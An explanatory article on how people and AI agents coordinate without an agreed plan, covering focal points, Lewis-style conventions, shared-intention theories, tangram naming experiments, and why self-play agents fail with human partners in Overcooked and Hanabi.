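# Coordination between people and AI agents without an agreed plan

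## What does it mean to coordinate without an agreed plan?

Coordination without an agreed plan happens when two or more agents fit their actions together without discussing beforehand who will do what. People do this every day in doorways, in traffic and in shared kitchens, relying on conventions, habits and guesses about what the other person is about to do. AI agents, programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal, face the same problem when they work alongside people and nobody has time to divide up the work. Game theorists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each developed their own terms for it, and these terms only partly correspond.

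### Two people in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to their own left or their own right. If both keep right they pass, and if both keep left they also pass. Otherwise they end up face to face. Game theorists describe such a situation with payoffs, numbers that stand for how good an outcome is for each party:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
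| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A textbook section, *16.4 Examples*, uses the same numbers for drivers choosing a side of the road, where either side works as long as everyone picks the same one.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices that neither party can improve on by changing alone. Both keeping right is one, because if A alone moves left, A's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Both keeping left is another. In a third, each walker tosses a fair coin to choose a side. If B keeps right with probability p, A earns p on average by keeping right and 1 − p by keeping left, so A has no reason to prefer either side when p is one half. The same is true for B, so neither gains by doing anything else, but they block each other half the time. Drivers hardly ever randomise, the textbook notes, but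 people in hallways often seem to, and then sidestep back and forth to get past each other.

Whether two walkers who block each other get past depends on their policies, the rules that map what each has observed to what it does next. If both follow the policy "after a block, switch sides", they switch together and block each other again, indefinitely. If both follow "after a block, stay put", they also remain blocked. If each switches independently with probability s, the chance that exactly one of them switches is 2s(1 − s), which is never more than one half, so even the best version of this shared policy needs two further attempts on average. If both follow a convention such as "keep right", they pass at the first attempt. A convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem, where another regularity would have worked as well. *Experimental study of the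 behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) interprets pedestrians' preference for one side as a convention in this sense.

The table simplifies a good deal, since real walkers adjust continuously. *Motor coordination* describes a laboratory version closer to that, in which pairs of subjects made reaching movements against a resisting force that represented the payoff and changed as they moved. Walkers may also have private reasons to favour a side, such as a door on the left. Kuzmics (2014), in *Coordination with independent private values*, adds such preferences to the game. Always passing left and always passing right remain equilibria, but some versions have further equilibria in which the walkers sometimes bump into each other even though neither tosses a coin, so a collision need not mean that either of them chose badly.

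By the arithmetic above, A only needs to know whether B is more likely than not to keep right. If so, A should keep right too. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (2024), a simulation of the corridor dance, represents a cultural norm only as a bias in what each pedestrian expects the other to do. In one scenario, both simulated pedestrians give a weight of 1.3 to the other passing on the left and 0.7 to the other passing on the right, and the rest of their planning stays the same.

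But if A suspects that B expects A to go left, A has reason to doubt that B will go right after all. Common knowledge removes this kind of doubt. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with mutual knowledge, where each party knows the fact but may not know whether the others do. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late and still think nobody else does. Once one student announces it to the class, it becomes common knowledge. People passing in a corridor don't make such announcements, and they mostly manage by making a reasonable guess and watching which way the other person turns.

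An AI agent often gets its policy through reinforcement learning. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and over thousands or millions of trials an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The usual goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a successful pass in the corridor earns a reward of 1. An agent whose partners keep right 80% of the time earns 0.8 on average by keeping right and 0.2 by keeping left, so training shifts its policy toward keeping right. In a building where people keep left 80% of the time, the trained agent would still keep right and earn only 0.2 on average. It learned to keep right without anyone proposing or accepting that rule, and its policy contains no record that keeping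 left would have worked as well if its partners had kept left.

### What an agreed plan would add

An agreed plan is a division of actions that the parties have explicitly discussed and accepted before acting. Philosophers mostly study a little wider concept called shared intention, which is roughly what makes "we intend to" true of two people, beyond "I intend to" being true of each.

Outward behaviour does not settle whether people share a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance performance. They are acting together only in the second version, although both scenes would look the same on film. Similarly, a human–AI team's good score does not by itself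 show that its members share a plan.

The philosopher Bratman argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that the difference lies in how individual intentions interlock. Suppose two people share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they travel there together, partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of the car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another on the way. Other things equal, each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's, and all this is largely in the open between them. If one house painter plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple, their plans do not fit, and on Bratman's view they do not yet share an intention to paint the house.

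Strangers who walk alongside each other on a crowded sidewalk without colliding respond to each other in complicated ways, but Bratman says they are not yet walking together. However, his conditions for acting together are sufficient but not necessary, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role. A pair that doesn't meet his conditions could therefore still be acting together.

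Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, starts from what the parties owe each other. Suppose Marta and José are walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops, Marta has the standing to demand that he carry on, which a bystander does not obviously have. Gilbert explains this by joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means acting as far as they can like a single endorser of the goal. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, under common knowledge, and neither can cancel it alone unless they have some special understanding. The goal need not be anyone's personal goal. Marta may privately plan to start a quarrel halfway, and José to complain about his knee, but on Gilbert's account they are still walking to the bank together.

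Bratman and Gilbert disagree about whether shared intention always involves obligations between the participants. Bratman thinks it often does but need not, and imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist that they owe each other nothing and still play perfectly well. Gilbert thinks the obligations are part of shared intention itself, but denies that they are moral ones, since partners in crime have them too. Neither theory requires a spoken agreement. For Bratman, an exchange of promises is just one thing that can connect two people's intentions, and for Gilbert, openly showing readiness to join in is enough. An agreed plan is therefore the most explicit of several ways to share an intention, and its absence does not by itself rule out shared intention.

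Computer scientists wanted definitions they could design agents from. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, developed a model called SharedPlans, in which a group has a collaborative plan when its members have

- a mutual belief about the recipe, meaning the steps that make up the action, even if only part of it is settled;
- individual intentions that the whole action be done, and that their collaborators succeed at their own steps;
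- individual or collaborative plans for the steps.

In their running example, Kate and Dan are making dinner together and agree that Kate will make the appetizer, Dan the lasagna, and both of them the dessert. Kate does not need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but they cannot both use the same pan at once, so they have to watch for such conflicts and speak up when they find one. An earlier formal theory, *On Acting Together* (1990), requires each team member to keep track of how the joint effort is going and to care whether it succeeds, and derives from this the kinds of messages members will often need to send. In the corridor example, there is no recipe, no commitment to the other's success, and no duty to report trouble.

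### Planned, emergent and habitual coordination

*Psychological Research on Joint Action* (Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz, 2011) distinguishes planned from emergent coordination. In planned coordination, each agent represents the joint outcome and its own part in it. Emergent coordination occurs when links between perception and action make several people behave alike without a joint plan. The paper lists four sources of emergent coordination. People fall into a common rhythm, called entrainment. Seeing the same object prompts them to take the same action, as when a bus pulls in. Watching an action primes the watcher to perform it. The watcher's motor system also predicts how the action will continue.

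Entrainment is hard to resist. In a 1997 experiment by Schmidt and O'Brien, which Knoblich and colleagues describe, two people sat side by side and each swung a hand-held pendulum at a comfortable speed while looking straight ahead. Halfway through each trial, they turned to watch each other's pendulums but were told to keep their own tempo. Their movements still became more closely correlated, and the pendulums swung in step or in exact opposition much more often than before.

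Planned coordination, in this scheme, requires much less than agreement. The smallest joint plan that Knoblich and colleagues recognise contains an outcome, one's own part, and some awareness that the outcome needs the support of another agent or force. They write this as "ME + X". The plan does not have to specify who X is or what X will do. A person who takes one end of a heavy table and waits for somebody to take the other has such a plan without having agreed anything with anyone.

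Butterfill, in *Coordinating Joint Action*, later restated the distinction between planned and emergent coordination. Coordination is planned when a collective goal-state drives it. A collective goal-state is a mental state, or more likely a structure of them, that specifies an outcome to which the actions are directed together. All other coordination is emergent. The restatement matters for the corridor example. A walker who keeps right because the other probably will is planning in relation to another's action, which sounds like planned coordination in the 2011 sense. But if the walker only wants to reach the far end, there is no collective goal, so the same pass is emergent in Butterfill's version.

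Butterfill also points out a trade-off between precision and flexibility. Entrainment lets expert musicians coordinate to within tens of milliseconds, but only where there is rhythm or repetition. Intentions apply almost anywhere but are far too coarse for such precise timing. They can explain why a couple is on the beach with two beakers of wine, but not how the couple brings the beakers together without spilling. So even people with an agreed plan rely on processes they never discussed to carry out much of it.

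Habit is neither clearly planned nor clearly emergent. A habit is a learned response to a familiar situation, carried out without thinking again about goals. It is more or less automatic, like the motion of the pendulums, but people can usually interrupt a habit once they notice it, and many habits began as deliberate choices. Skill is closer to planning. It is also practised and partly automatic, but people using a skill keep a goal in mind and adjust to circumstances. The same drive to work can be mostly habit on a clear morning and mostly skill on ice. Groups vary in the same way. Some settle on a goal and then carry on by habit. Newcomers can pick up the habit without ever having settled on anything, and people with a similar upbringing may coordinate the first time they meet.

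Martens and Roelofs (2019), in *Implicit Coordination*, describe a family that once decided on a time for dinner and a seat for each person. At first everyone had to remember the arrangement. Years later, they get hungry and wander towards the kitchen just before dinner, and sit in the right places without thinking about it. Martens and Roelofs say the intention has become implicit. They call an intention explicit if it is available for reflection, meaning that a person can know about it without effort and without inferring it from other evidence. An intention can therefore be explicit even if nobody has said it aloud, and a plan the family once argued over can become implicit.

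The family is still acting jointly when it drifts to the table under Butterfill's definition, which counts any event made up of two or more agents' actions as a joint action. That would include the movements of a shoal if fish are agents. The family's action could also count as joint under Bratman's theory, which lets the interlocking contents be tacit as long as the right dispositions are there. Gilbert's theory is harder to apply. Nobody has rescinded the old commitment, so it presumably stands, but acting together also requires each person to act in light of it, and it is doubtful that someone half-asleep does.

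Martens and Roelofs treat coordination as a matter of degree, depending on how much the parties' aims overlap and how far each party acts because it is aware that the others are acting too. They call it quasi-joint action when both conditions hold to a fair degree, but more loosely than in standard joint action.

Much of this is a dispute about a label, based on imagined cases, but one consequence goes beyond wording. Martens and Roelofs imagine shoppers who avoid brand X and explain this by their own ethics, though each is also responding to what everyone else avoids. Even if every shopper came to believe that brand Y is worse, they might keep avoiding X because the others do. If that is right, correcting one party's beliefs may do little to change a habit sustained by expectations about other people.

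### No messages, no negotiation, no explicit goal

People use "without a plan" to mean without communication, without negotiation, or without a common goal that each party could readily state. Communication is sending signals. In negotiation, which is narrower, someone proposes who will do what, and someone else accepts, refuses or counters. The parties may have or lack such a common goal whether or not they communicate or negotiate.

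| Case | Messages? | Negotiation? | Explicit common goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate and Dan divide up the dinner aloud | yes | yes | yes |
| A cyclist calls "on your left" and overtakes a walker | yes | no | no |
| Two cooks see what is missing and silently start on different dishes | no | no | yes |
| Two people swing pendulums and fall into step | no | no | no |

Only Kate and Dan have an agreed plan, because they negotiated one. Without negotiation there is no agreed plan, even if the parties exchange many signals and the goal is obvious.

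A plan made by one party alone is not an agreed plan, even if it is a very good one. A kitchen robot might compute its next twenty moves and forecast what the cook beside it will do at each step, but never show the cook any of it. Two private plans don't add up to a shared one either. If Kate and Dan each privately decide to use the only large pan at six o'clock, each plan is sound on its own, but they cannot both succeed. This is why Grosz and Kraus hold that a collaborative plan cannot be recast simply as a collection of individual plans. Private plans may happen to fit, but Bratman also requires each party to intend that they fit and to be ready to adjust them when they stop fitting. He allows that there may be creatures who plan their own affairs and are good at strategic interaction, but cannot share an intention with anyone. A program that forecasts its partner accurately and does nothing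 more could be one of them.

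## How do people settle on a convention without discussing it?

Two strangers have no shared past, so their private plans will fit together only by luck or because both notice the same clue. People who meet again can also use what happened last time.

### First encounters

The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if they could not talk beforehand. Any place and time would work as long as both people chose the same ones. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out and because they expect others to choose it too. People already think of the station as a meeting place, although a library or a bar would work just as well.

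Schelling also tried smaller puzzles. In one, two people each name heads or tails and win if they match. Of 22 people in one role, 16 said heads, as did 15 of 22 in the other. A random pair, one from each role, would match about 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Focal points helped far more when three people had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. Nine of 12 people in the first role chose ABC, as did 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. A random trio, one from each role, would agree on ABC about 55% of the time, while three people choosing an order at random would agree on any order only about 3% of the time. These were informal surveys, but Mehta, Starmer and Sugden later found similar effects in controlled experiments with money at stake.

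How people find the focal point is less clear. They may guess what comes to mind first for other people and choose that. Or they may think as a team and ask what "we" should do. According to virtual bargaining, a theory of the second sort, people imagine the negotiation they could have had and then do what they would most likely have agreed to. This works well if there is one obvious agreement, but often there are several, as when two cars want to turn across each other's path and either could go first.

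Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, tested what people do in that situation. Two players who cannot communicate play 30 rounds together. In each round, both decide at the same moment whether to press a button. Pressing steals points from the other player, but if exactly one of them presses, both also get a large bonus. In the second experiment, the payoffs were:

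| | B presses | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A presses** | −1, −1 | 7, 3 |
| **A holds back** | 3, 7 | 1, 1 |

One player has to press while the other doesn't, and each would rather be the one who presses. If they take turns, each averages 5 points a round, compared with 2.2 if they randomise in equilibrium, each pressing with probability 3/5.

Each player has a colour, red or blue, and both see a coloured die rolled before every round. They can use the die like a traffic light, with each player pressing when it shows their own colour. Pressing when it shows the other player's colour would work just as well, and so would ignoring the die and taking turns.

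In the first experiment, which had 118 participants after exclusions, the die could also come up yellow, and the sizes of the bonus and the theft varied. Players pressed in about 72% of rounds when the die showed their own colour, 58% when it showed yellow and 45% when it showed their partner's colour. The share of pairs that got the large bonus rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last.

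The second experiment, with 126 participants, kept the payoffs fixed and used three different dice. One was red and blue, one was green and yellow (so that neither player's colour ever came up), and one was yellow on every side. Coordination improved over time with all three. Some pairs settled into complementary strategies for most of the game. Nine divided the colours, nine alternated, and in eleven one player always pressed while the other never did. That last arrangement is stable, but two equals would be unlikely to agree on it if they could talk.

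Le Pargneux and colleagues also fitted a model to the choices. It keeps a running count for each kind of round (odd, even, red, blue and so on), which goes up by one when the partner presses and down by one when the partner holds back. The attraction of pressing is

U = −w₁ · v(odd or even) − w₂ · v(colour),

where each v is the count for the current kind of round and the weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person. The probability of pressing is 1/(1 + e^−U). If my partner usually presses on red, I become less likely to press on red. In the second experiment, this model predicted 73.6% of choices correctly, against 59.7% for a simple reinforcement learning model.

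This is weaker support for virtual bargaining than it looks. In the first round all the counts are zero, so the formula gives a probability of one half and doesn't explain how strangers begin. It also only counts what the partner did, without simulating a negotiation. The rival learning model kept one value for pressing and one for holding back, whatever the die showed, so it could never have learned to press only on red. A learner that kept separate values for each colour would have been a fairer comparison. Players' tendency to press on their own colour is better evidence that they saw the die as a possible agreement, since the opposite rule would have had the same payoff. But this tendency was modest in the second experiment, with 55% pressing on their own colour and 44% on their partner's.

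### Repeating what worked

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of the conventions such pairs are moving towards. He defined a convention as a regular way of handling a recurring coordination problem that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow provided that the others do. All of this must also be common knowledge. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, shortens the definition to behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and imagines that without a convention, two drivers who approach each other would have to get out and negotiate which side to take.

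Lewis had groups of people in mind, but *Convention for One Thought* (2026) extends his idea of convention to a single person, who often has to coordinate with their own past and future self and develops arbitrary patterns for doing so. If this extension is right, some habits are conventions, such as always leaving the keys in the same bowl. Lewis had briefly considered a convention among the "time-slices" of one man, but seems to have thought it unusual.

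Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players who want the same thing, play the same game repeatedly and are unsure how their partner will choose among equally good solutions. In their examples, the players choose at random until they happen to match, then repeat the match, using the precedent as a focal point.

In the corridor, this is the coin-tossing from earlier. Each round works half the time, so the chance that the walkers are still unmatched after k rounds is (1/2)^k, which is one in eight after three rounds and less than one in a thousand after ten. The walkers always use one round, and half the time they then have to start again, so the expected number of rounds E satisfies E = 1 + E/2, which gives E = 2. Once they have passed each other, each keeps to the side that worked and no longer needs the coin.

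Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) prove in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* that, with two options, no other rule is faster on average, as long as both players follow the same rule and share no labels that single out one option. They also mention that two computers running the same pseudorandom number generator could swap sides in the same rounds forever and never coordinate.

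With N options, a pair that picks at random every time matches with probability 1/N per round and needs N rounds on average. People who remember the first round can do much better. Suppose they fail to match. From then on, each of them either stays with their own first choice or moves to their partner's, with equal probability. Now they match half the time, however many options there were to begin with, so they need two more rounds on average. The expected total is

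(1/N) · 1 + (1 − 1/N) · 3 = 3 − 2/N.

This is always less than 3. An even faster rule exists for three and five options. With three, if the players pick different options in the first round, exactly one option remains untried. Both pick it in the second round, so they are certain to match.

| Number of options | Expected rounds, picking at random every time | Expected rounds, making best use of the first choices |
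|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1⅔ |
| 4 | 4 | 2½ |
| 5 | 5 | 2⅓ |
| 6 | 6 | 2⅔ |
| 100 | 100 | 2.98 |

When the number of options, N, is odd, a rule of this kind can guarantee a match within (N + 1)/2 rounds, but when N is even, no such rule can guarantee one in any fixed number of rounds. Two people in a corridor, who have two options, are therefore worse off than two people choosing among three doors.

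Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object to the second half of the recipe, "then repeat the match". Suppose the walkers have just passed each other on the right. Both "keep right" and "alternate between right and left" fit that history, and either would let them pass every time if they both followed it. A longer run of successes doesn't help, because infinitely many rules fit any finite run but prescribe different next moves. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the players must already share a convention for extending past play into the future, and that rationality alone cannot supply it.

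Kuusisto and Rönnholm reply that in their games the fastest rule is unique except when there are four options, so rational players should adopt it. This works for finding a first match, but their games end there, and the objection is about how players keep matching afterwards. Goyal and Janssen accept that real people are good at coordinating, and it's hard to imagine many walkers switching sides after a successful pass. But Goyal and Janssen's argument means that "do what worked last time" is itself something the parties share, and an artificial partner will share it only if its design or training has put it there.

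### How a population drifts to one convention

In a large building, a walker meets somebody different each time, so no pair has a past encounter to repeat. *Conventions revisited* recounts Lewis's suggestion that conventions might arise anyway, from people following simple adaptive rules. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young turned this idea into a mathematical model that requires no common knowledge and little rationality.

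In each period of the model, randomly chosen members of the population play. Each of them looks only at a random sample of what others did recently and chooses whatever would do best against that sample. With a small probability, they choose something else by mistake. If a few walkers happen to see mostly people keeping right, they keep right too. That makes the next sample more likely to show the same, and eventually nearly everyone keeps right. In another building, chance could just as well have produced the opposite convention.

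A cluster of mistakes can shift the population from one convention to another. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in the convention that is hardest to dislodge. Young calls this convention stochastically stable, and it is not necessarily the best one for everybody.

For example, suppose colleagues exchange files in either an old format or a new one. The old format is worth 3 to its user whatever the other person does. The new one is worth 4 if both use it and 0 otherwise, so everyone would be better off if they all used the new format. Suppose also that each person chooses a format based on a sample of ten recent exchanges. The new format is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the sample used it, which means at least eight out of ten.

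If everybody uses the new format, three mistakes can start a switch back to the old one. Someone whose sample contains all three expects 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from the new format and 3 from the old one, so they switch back. If everybody uses the old format, it takes eight mistakes to start a switch to the new one. If people err once in a hundred choices, eight mistakes in a row are ten billion times less likely than three. So over the long run, this population uses the old format nearly all the time. Game theorists call the old format risk-dominant because it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to use either.

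In a later review, *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) describes how norms persist for long periods and then change suddenly. In the early 1960s, a change in US law let people retire at 62 with essentially the same expected benefits as at 65, but people kept retiring at 65 in large numbers until well into the 1990s. Foot binding lasted for centuries in China and then disappeared almost completely within a generation.

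These cases fit the model, but a model that allows both long persistence and sudden change would fit many histories. Young also says that the theory does not directly predict how long a population will take to settle. The same review describes a sharper test, a 2014 experiment by Gallo. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a seller over 17 units, and if the buyer's and seller's demands added up to more than 17, both got nothing. The buyers knew that the seller was a computer program that sampled their past demands and usually chose the best response. Each buyer saw a few of the seller's recent demands on neighbouring buyers.

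In 11 of 13 trials with a regular network, where every buyer had four neighbours, at least five of the six buyers eventually demanded the same amount for four rounds in a row. The amount differed between trials, from 9 to 14 units. Young's theory predicts that a group does worse if some of its members see very little, because a few unusual demands are enough to change those members' expectations. Gallo compared the regular network with a star, in which five of the six buyers had only one neighbour, and found that demands were about 10% higher in the regular network. One wouldn't predict this from common sense alone, so I count it as real support for the sampling part of the model.

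### Names for strange figures

Words are also conventions. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, apply Lewis's account to conversation, where partners must coordinate on what their words refer to. The classic experiment on this uses tangrams, which are figures made from seven simple shapes and have no standard names. Researchers have since adapted the experiment for AI partners.

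In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of students play a matching game. The two students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had them shuffled. They had to get the matcher's figures into the director's order, and could talk as much as they liked. Each pair completed six trials, with the figures in a new order for each.

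One director introduced a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth trial this had become "the ice skater". Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first trial and 8 in the sixth, and their turns fell from an average of 3.7 to about one. Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Some of this shortening could come from practice, or from having fewer figures left to choose from. Within the first trial, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each position they filled, which makes sense because the last figure hardly needs describing. But the number of remaining figures shrinks the same way in every trial, and by the sixth trial the drop was only 0.4 words per position. By then each pair had names that worked regardless of which other figures remained.

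The partners talk constantly, but mostly to get the current card into place, and the name is a by-product. The name can take a while to settle. In a later version of the game, one director first described a figure as riding a bike, lying in bed, small, and having a leg up. The director kept "riding a bike" into the third trial, then switched to "cyclist" in the fourth and stayed with it.

### Reasoning about the partner or repeating familiar words

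Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening by what the partners know about each other. The director presents a description, and the matcher accepts it, questions it or offers another. Both try to make sure they have understood each other before they go on. An accepted description becomes part of their common ground, the knowledge they share and know they share, so next time a shorter version is enough. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) add that partners need matching beliefs about what this common ground contains to understand each other efficiently. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs support their explanation with an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that people shorten their descriptions only if the listener can speak in return.

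A simpler explanation is that the director, having said "ice skater" once, finds it easier to say again, whoever is listening. The psychologist Boaz Keysar pointed out that the results of many experiments on common ground fit both explanations, because the words both partners know are also the ones that come most easily to the speaker. Speakers are more likely to reuse their own expressions than their partner's, which fits the simpler explanation better.

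Bangerter, Mayor and Knutsen, in *Lexical entrainment without conceptual pacts?*, tried to separate convergence in vocabulary from agreement on names for particular figures. Some pairs played the usual game, in which the figures recurred. Others got new figures on every trial, so they could never reuse a figure's name. Even so, the vocabulary of the pairs with new figures became less varied over time in all three experiments. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that these pairs had learned that the figures were human-like shapes with heads and limbs, and had found a routine for describing them. So some of the convergence doesn't need an understanding about any particular figure. But pairs with new figures used significantly fewer words over time in only one of the three experiments, while pairs with recurring figures did so in all three.

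The third experiment replaced the matcher halfway through. With the usual figures, the number of words rose sharply when the new matcher arrived. Both explanations can account for this, since the count included both people's words and a newcomer who has never heard of "the ice skater" will ask questions. The change in articles better distinguishes the explanations. Pairs had been moving from "a" to "the" as figures became familiar, but they temporarily went back to "a" with the new matcher. If the director were only repeating the most familiar phrase, "the ice skater" should have stayed the same. The director seems to have kept track of who knew what, although noticing that the partner was new would be enough for that, without an elaborate theory of the partner's mind. Pairs then quickly regained their earlier efficiency, presumably because the director still remembered the names and only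 the matcher had to learn them.

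## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people?

The directors in the tangram game had to adjust when a new matcher arrived. An agent trained only with copies of itself never has to do this during training, because its partner runs the same policy and shares all its conventions, however strange.

Training an agent with copies of itself is called self-play, and it has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why that success doesn't carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, if a program plans for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes only help it. In their example, the program picks a branch that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the program picks the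 branch where both sides could get 8, but the person goes the wrong way and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

### Self-play and cross-play

Suppose a training run produces a pair of policies π = (π¹, π²), one for each seat in a two-player game. The run's self-play return is the expected sum of rewards when the two play together:

J(π¹, π²) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

A second run, started from different random numbers, produces ρ = (ρ¹, ρ²). The cross-play return averages the two ways of mixing the runs:

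XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²)].

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, use these definitions and illustrate them with two chess players who greet each other. The players share a reward of 1 if their greetings match and −1 if one offers a hand and the other a fist:

| | Handshake | Fist bump |
|---|---|---|
| **Handshake** | 1 | −1 |
| **Fist bump** | −1 | 1 |

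In one training run, the agent learns to shake hands in both seats, and in another it learns to bump fists. Each run gets a self-play return of 1, the maximum, so self-play doesn't reveal a problem. But when agents from the two runs are paired, they get −1 whichever seat each takes, so the cross-play return is XP = ½(−1 − 1) = −1.

Each training run learns one of the greetings by chance. If half of all runs learn each one, agents from two independent runs score 0 on average when paired. Robots that learn to dodge each other in self-play have the same problem. Some learn to swerve left and others right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out.

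Researchers often train several agents and record the score of every pairing in a table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses such a table to identify conventions, and counts two policies as compatible if they score well together. A low score off the diagonal shows that two agents' conventions clash, but not what the conventions are.

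### Two cooks in a kitchen

Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for research. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

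The game has five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other, and in Coordination Ring they move around a narrow loop. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the job.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, some in a population of AI agents, and some with a program that imitated recorded human play. The first two kinds did very well with their usual partners. With a human proxy, a separate program that also imitated human play, they struggled to do even as well as a program that simply imitated people.

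Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with imitations of humans scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage over each of the other agents was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation.

The failures were often simple. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and would wait there for the person to collect a soup while they were busy filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, agents usually relied on traffic going one way around the loop at any given point in the task. People didn't favor either direction, and the agent couldn't adjust when they came the other way, so it kept walking into them until they gave way.

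People gave way to the agents, so the agents' scores overstated how well they coordinated. In Cramped Room, the agents would deliver soup along only one path, and people learned to stay out of it. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the differences were smaller with real people than with the human proxy, which couldn't adapt.

The imitation program acted more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent trained with it may instead have benefited just from seeing more varied situations, whether or not the program resembled people. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, because training with a population should also have added variety but didn't fix the problem, but they allow that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

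Researchers still use these kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) presents a method that beats earlier ones in all five kitchens, in cross-play and with human proxies. It also tests six methods with 73 people in two of the kitchens.

### Cards you cannot see

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which you see everyone's cards except your own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards.

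On your turn, you do one of three things:

- You give a hint by naming a colour or a rank and pointing out all of your partner's cards that match it. This uses up one of eight tokens.
- You discard a card, which recovers a token.
- You play a card. If it doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when the last life is gone.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play. So players have to work out why their partner gave each hint. Even beginners do this in their first game. They point out playable cards, and they play cards they know only partly, assuming their partner had a reason to mention them.

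Bard and colleagues trained agents in self-play for up to 20 billion steps. In the two-player game, one type averaged 22.7 points, close to the 23.0 of SmartBot, the best hand-written program. They paired the ten best separately trained agents of this type with each other. Every agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other partner. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the partner's fourth card could probably be discarded, while another used them to tell its partner which card to play.

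The scores are almost nothing partly because Bard and colleagues give zero to any game in which the team loses its third life, even if it had already played fifteen cards. A second type of agent, which remembered only the last action, learned nearly the same strategy in every run, so incompatible conventions are not inevitable. Bard and colleagues think this is partly because so little memory leaves far fewer strategies to choose from.

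Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a similarly large drop with a newer agent. Over 12 training runs, it averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one case, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with a self-play agent and one with an agent trained by other-play, a method designed for unfamiliar partners. The self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and still scored 20.99 with agents from other training runs that differed only in their random numbers. With people, it scored 9.15, and 85% of the games ended because the team lost its last life. The other-play agent scored 15.75 with people, and 45% of its games ended that way.

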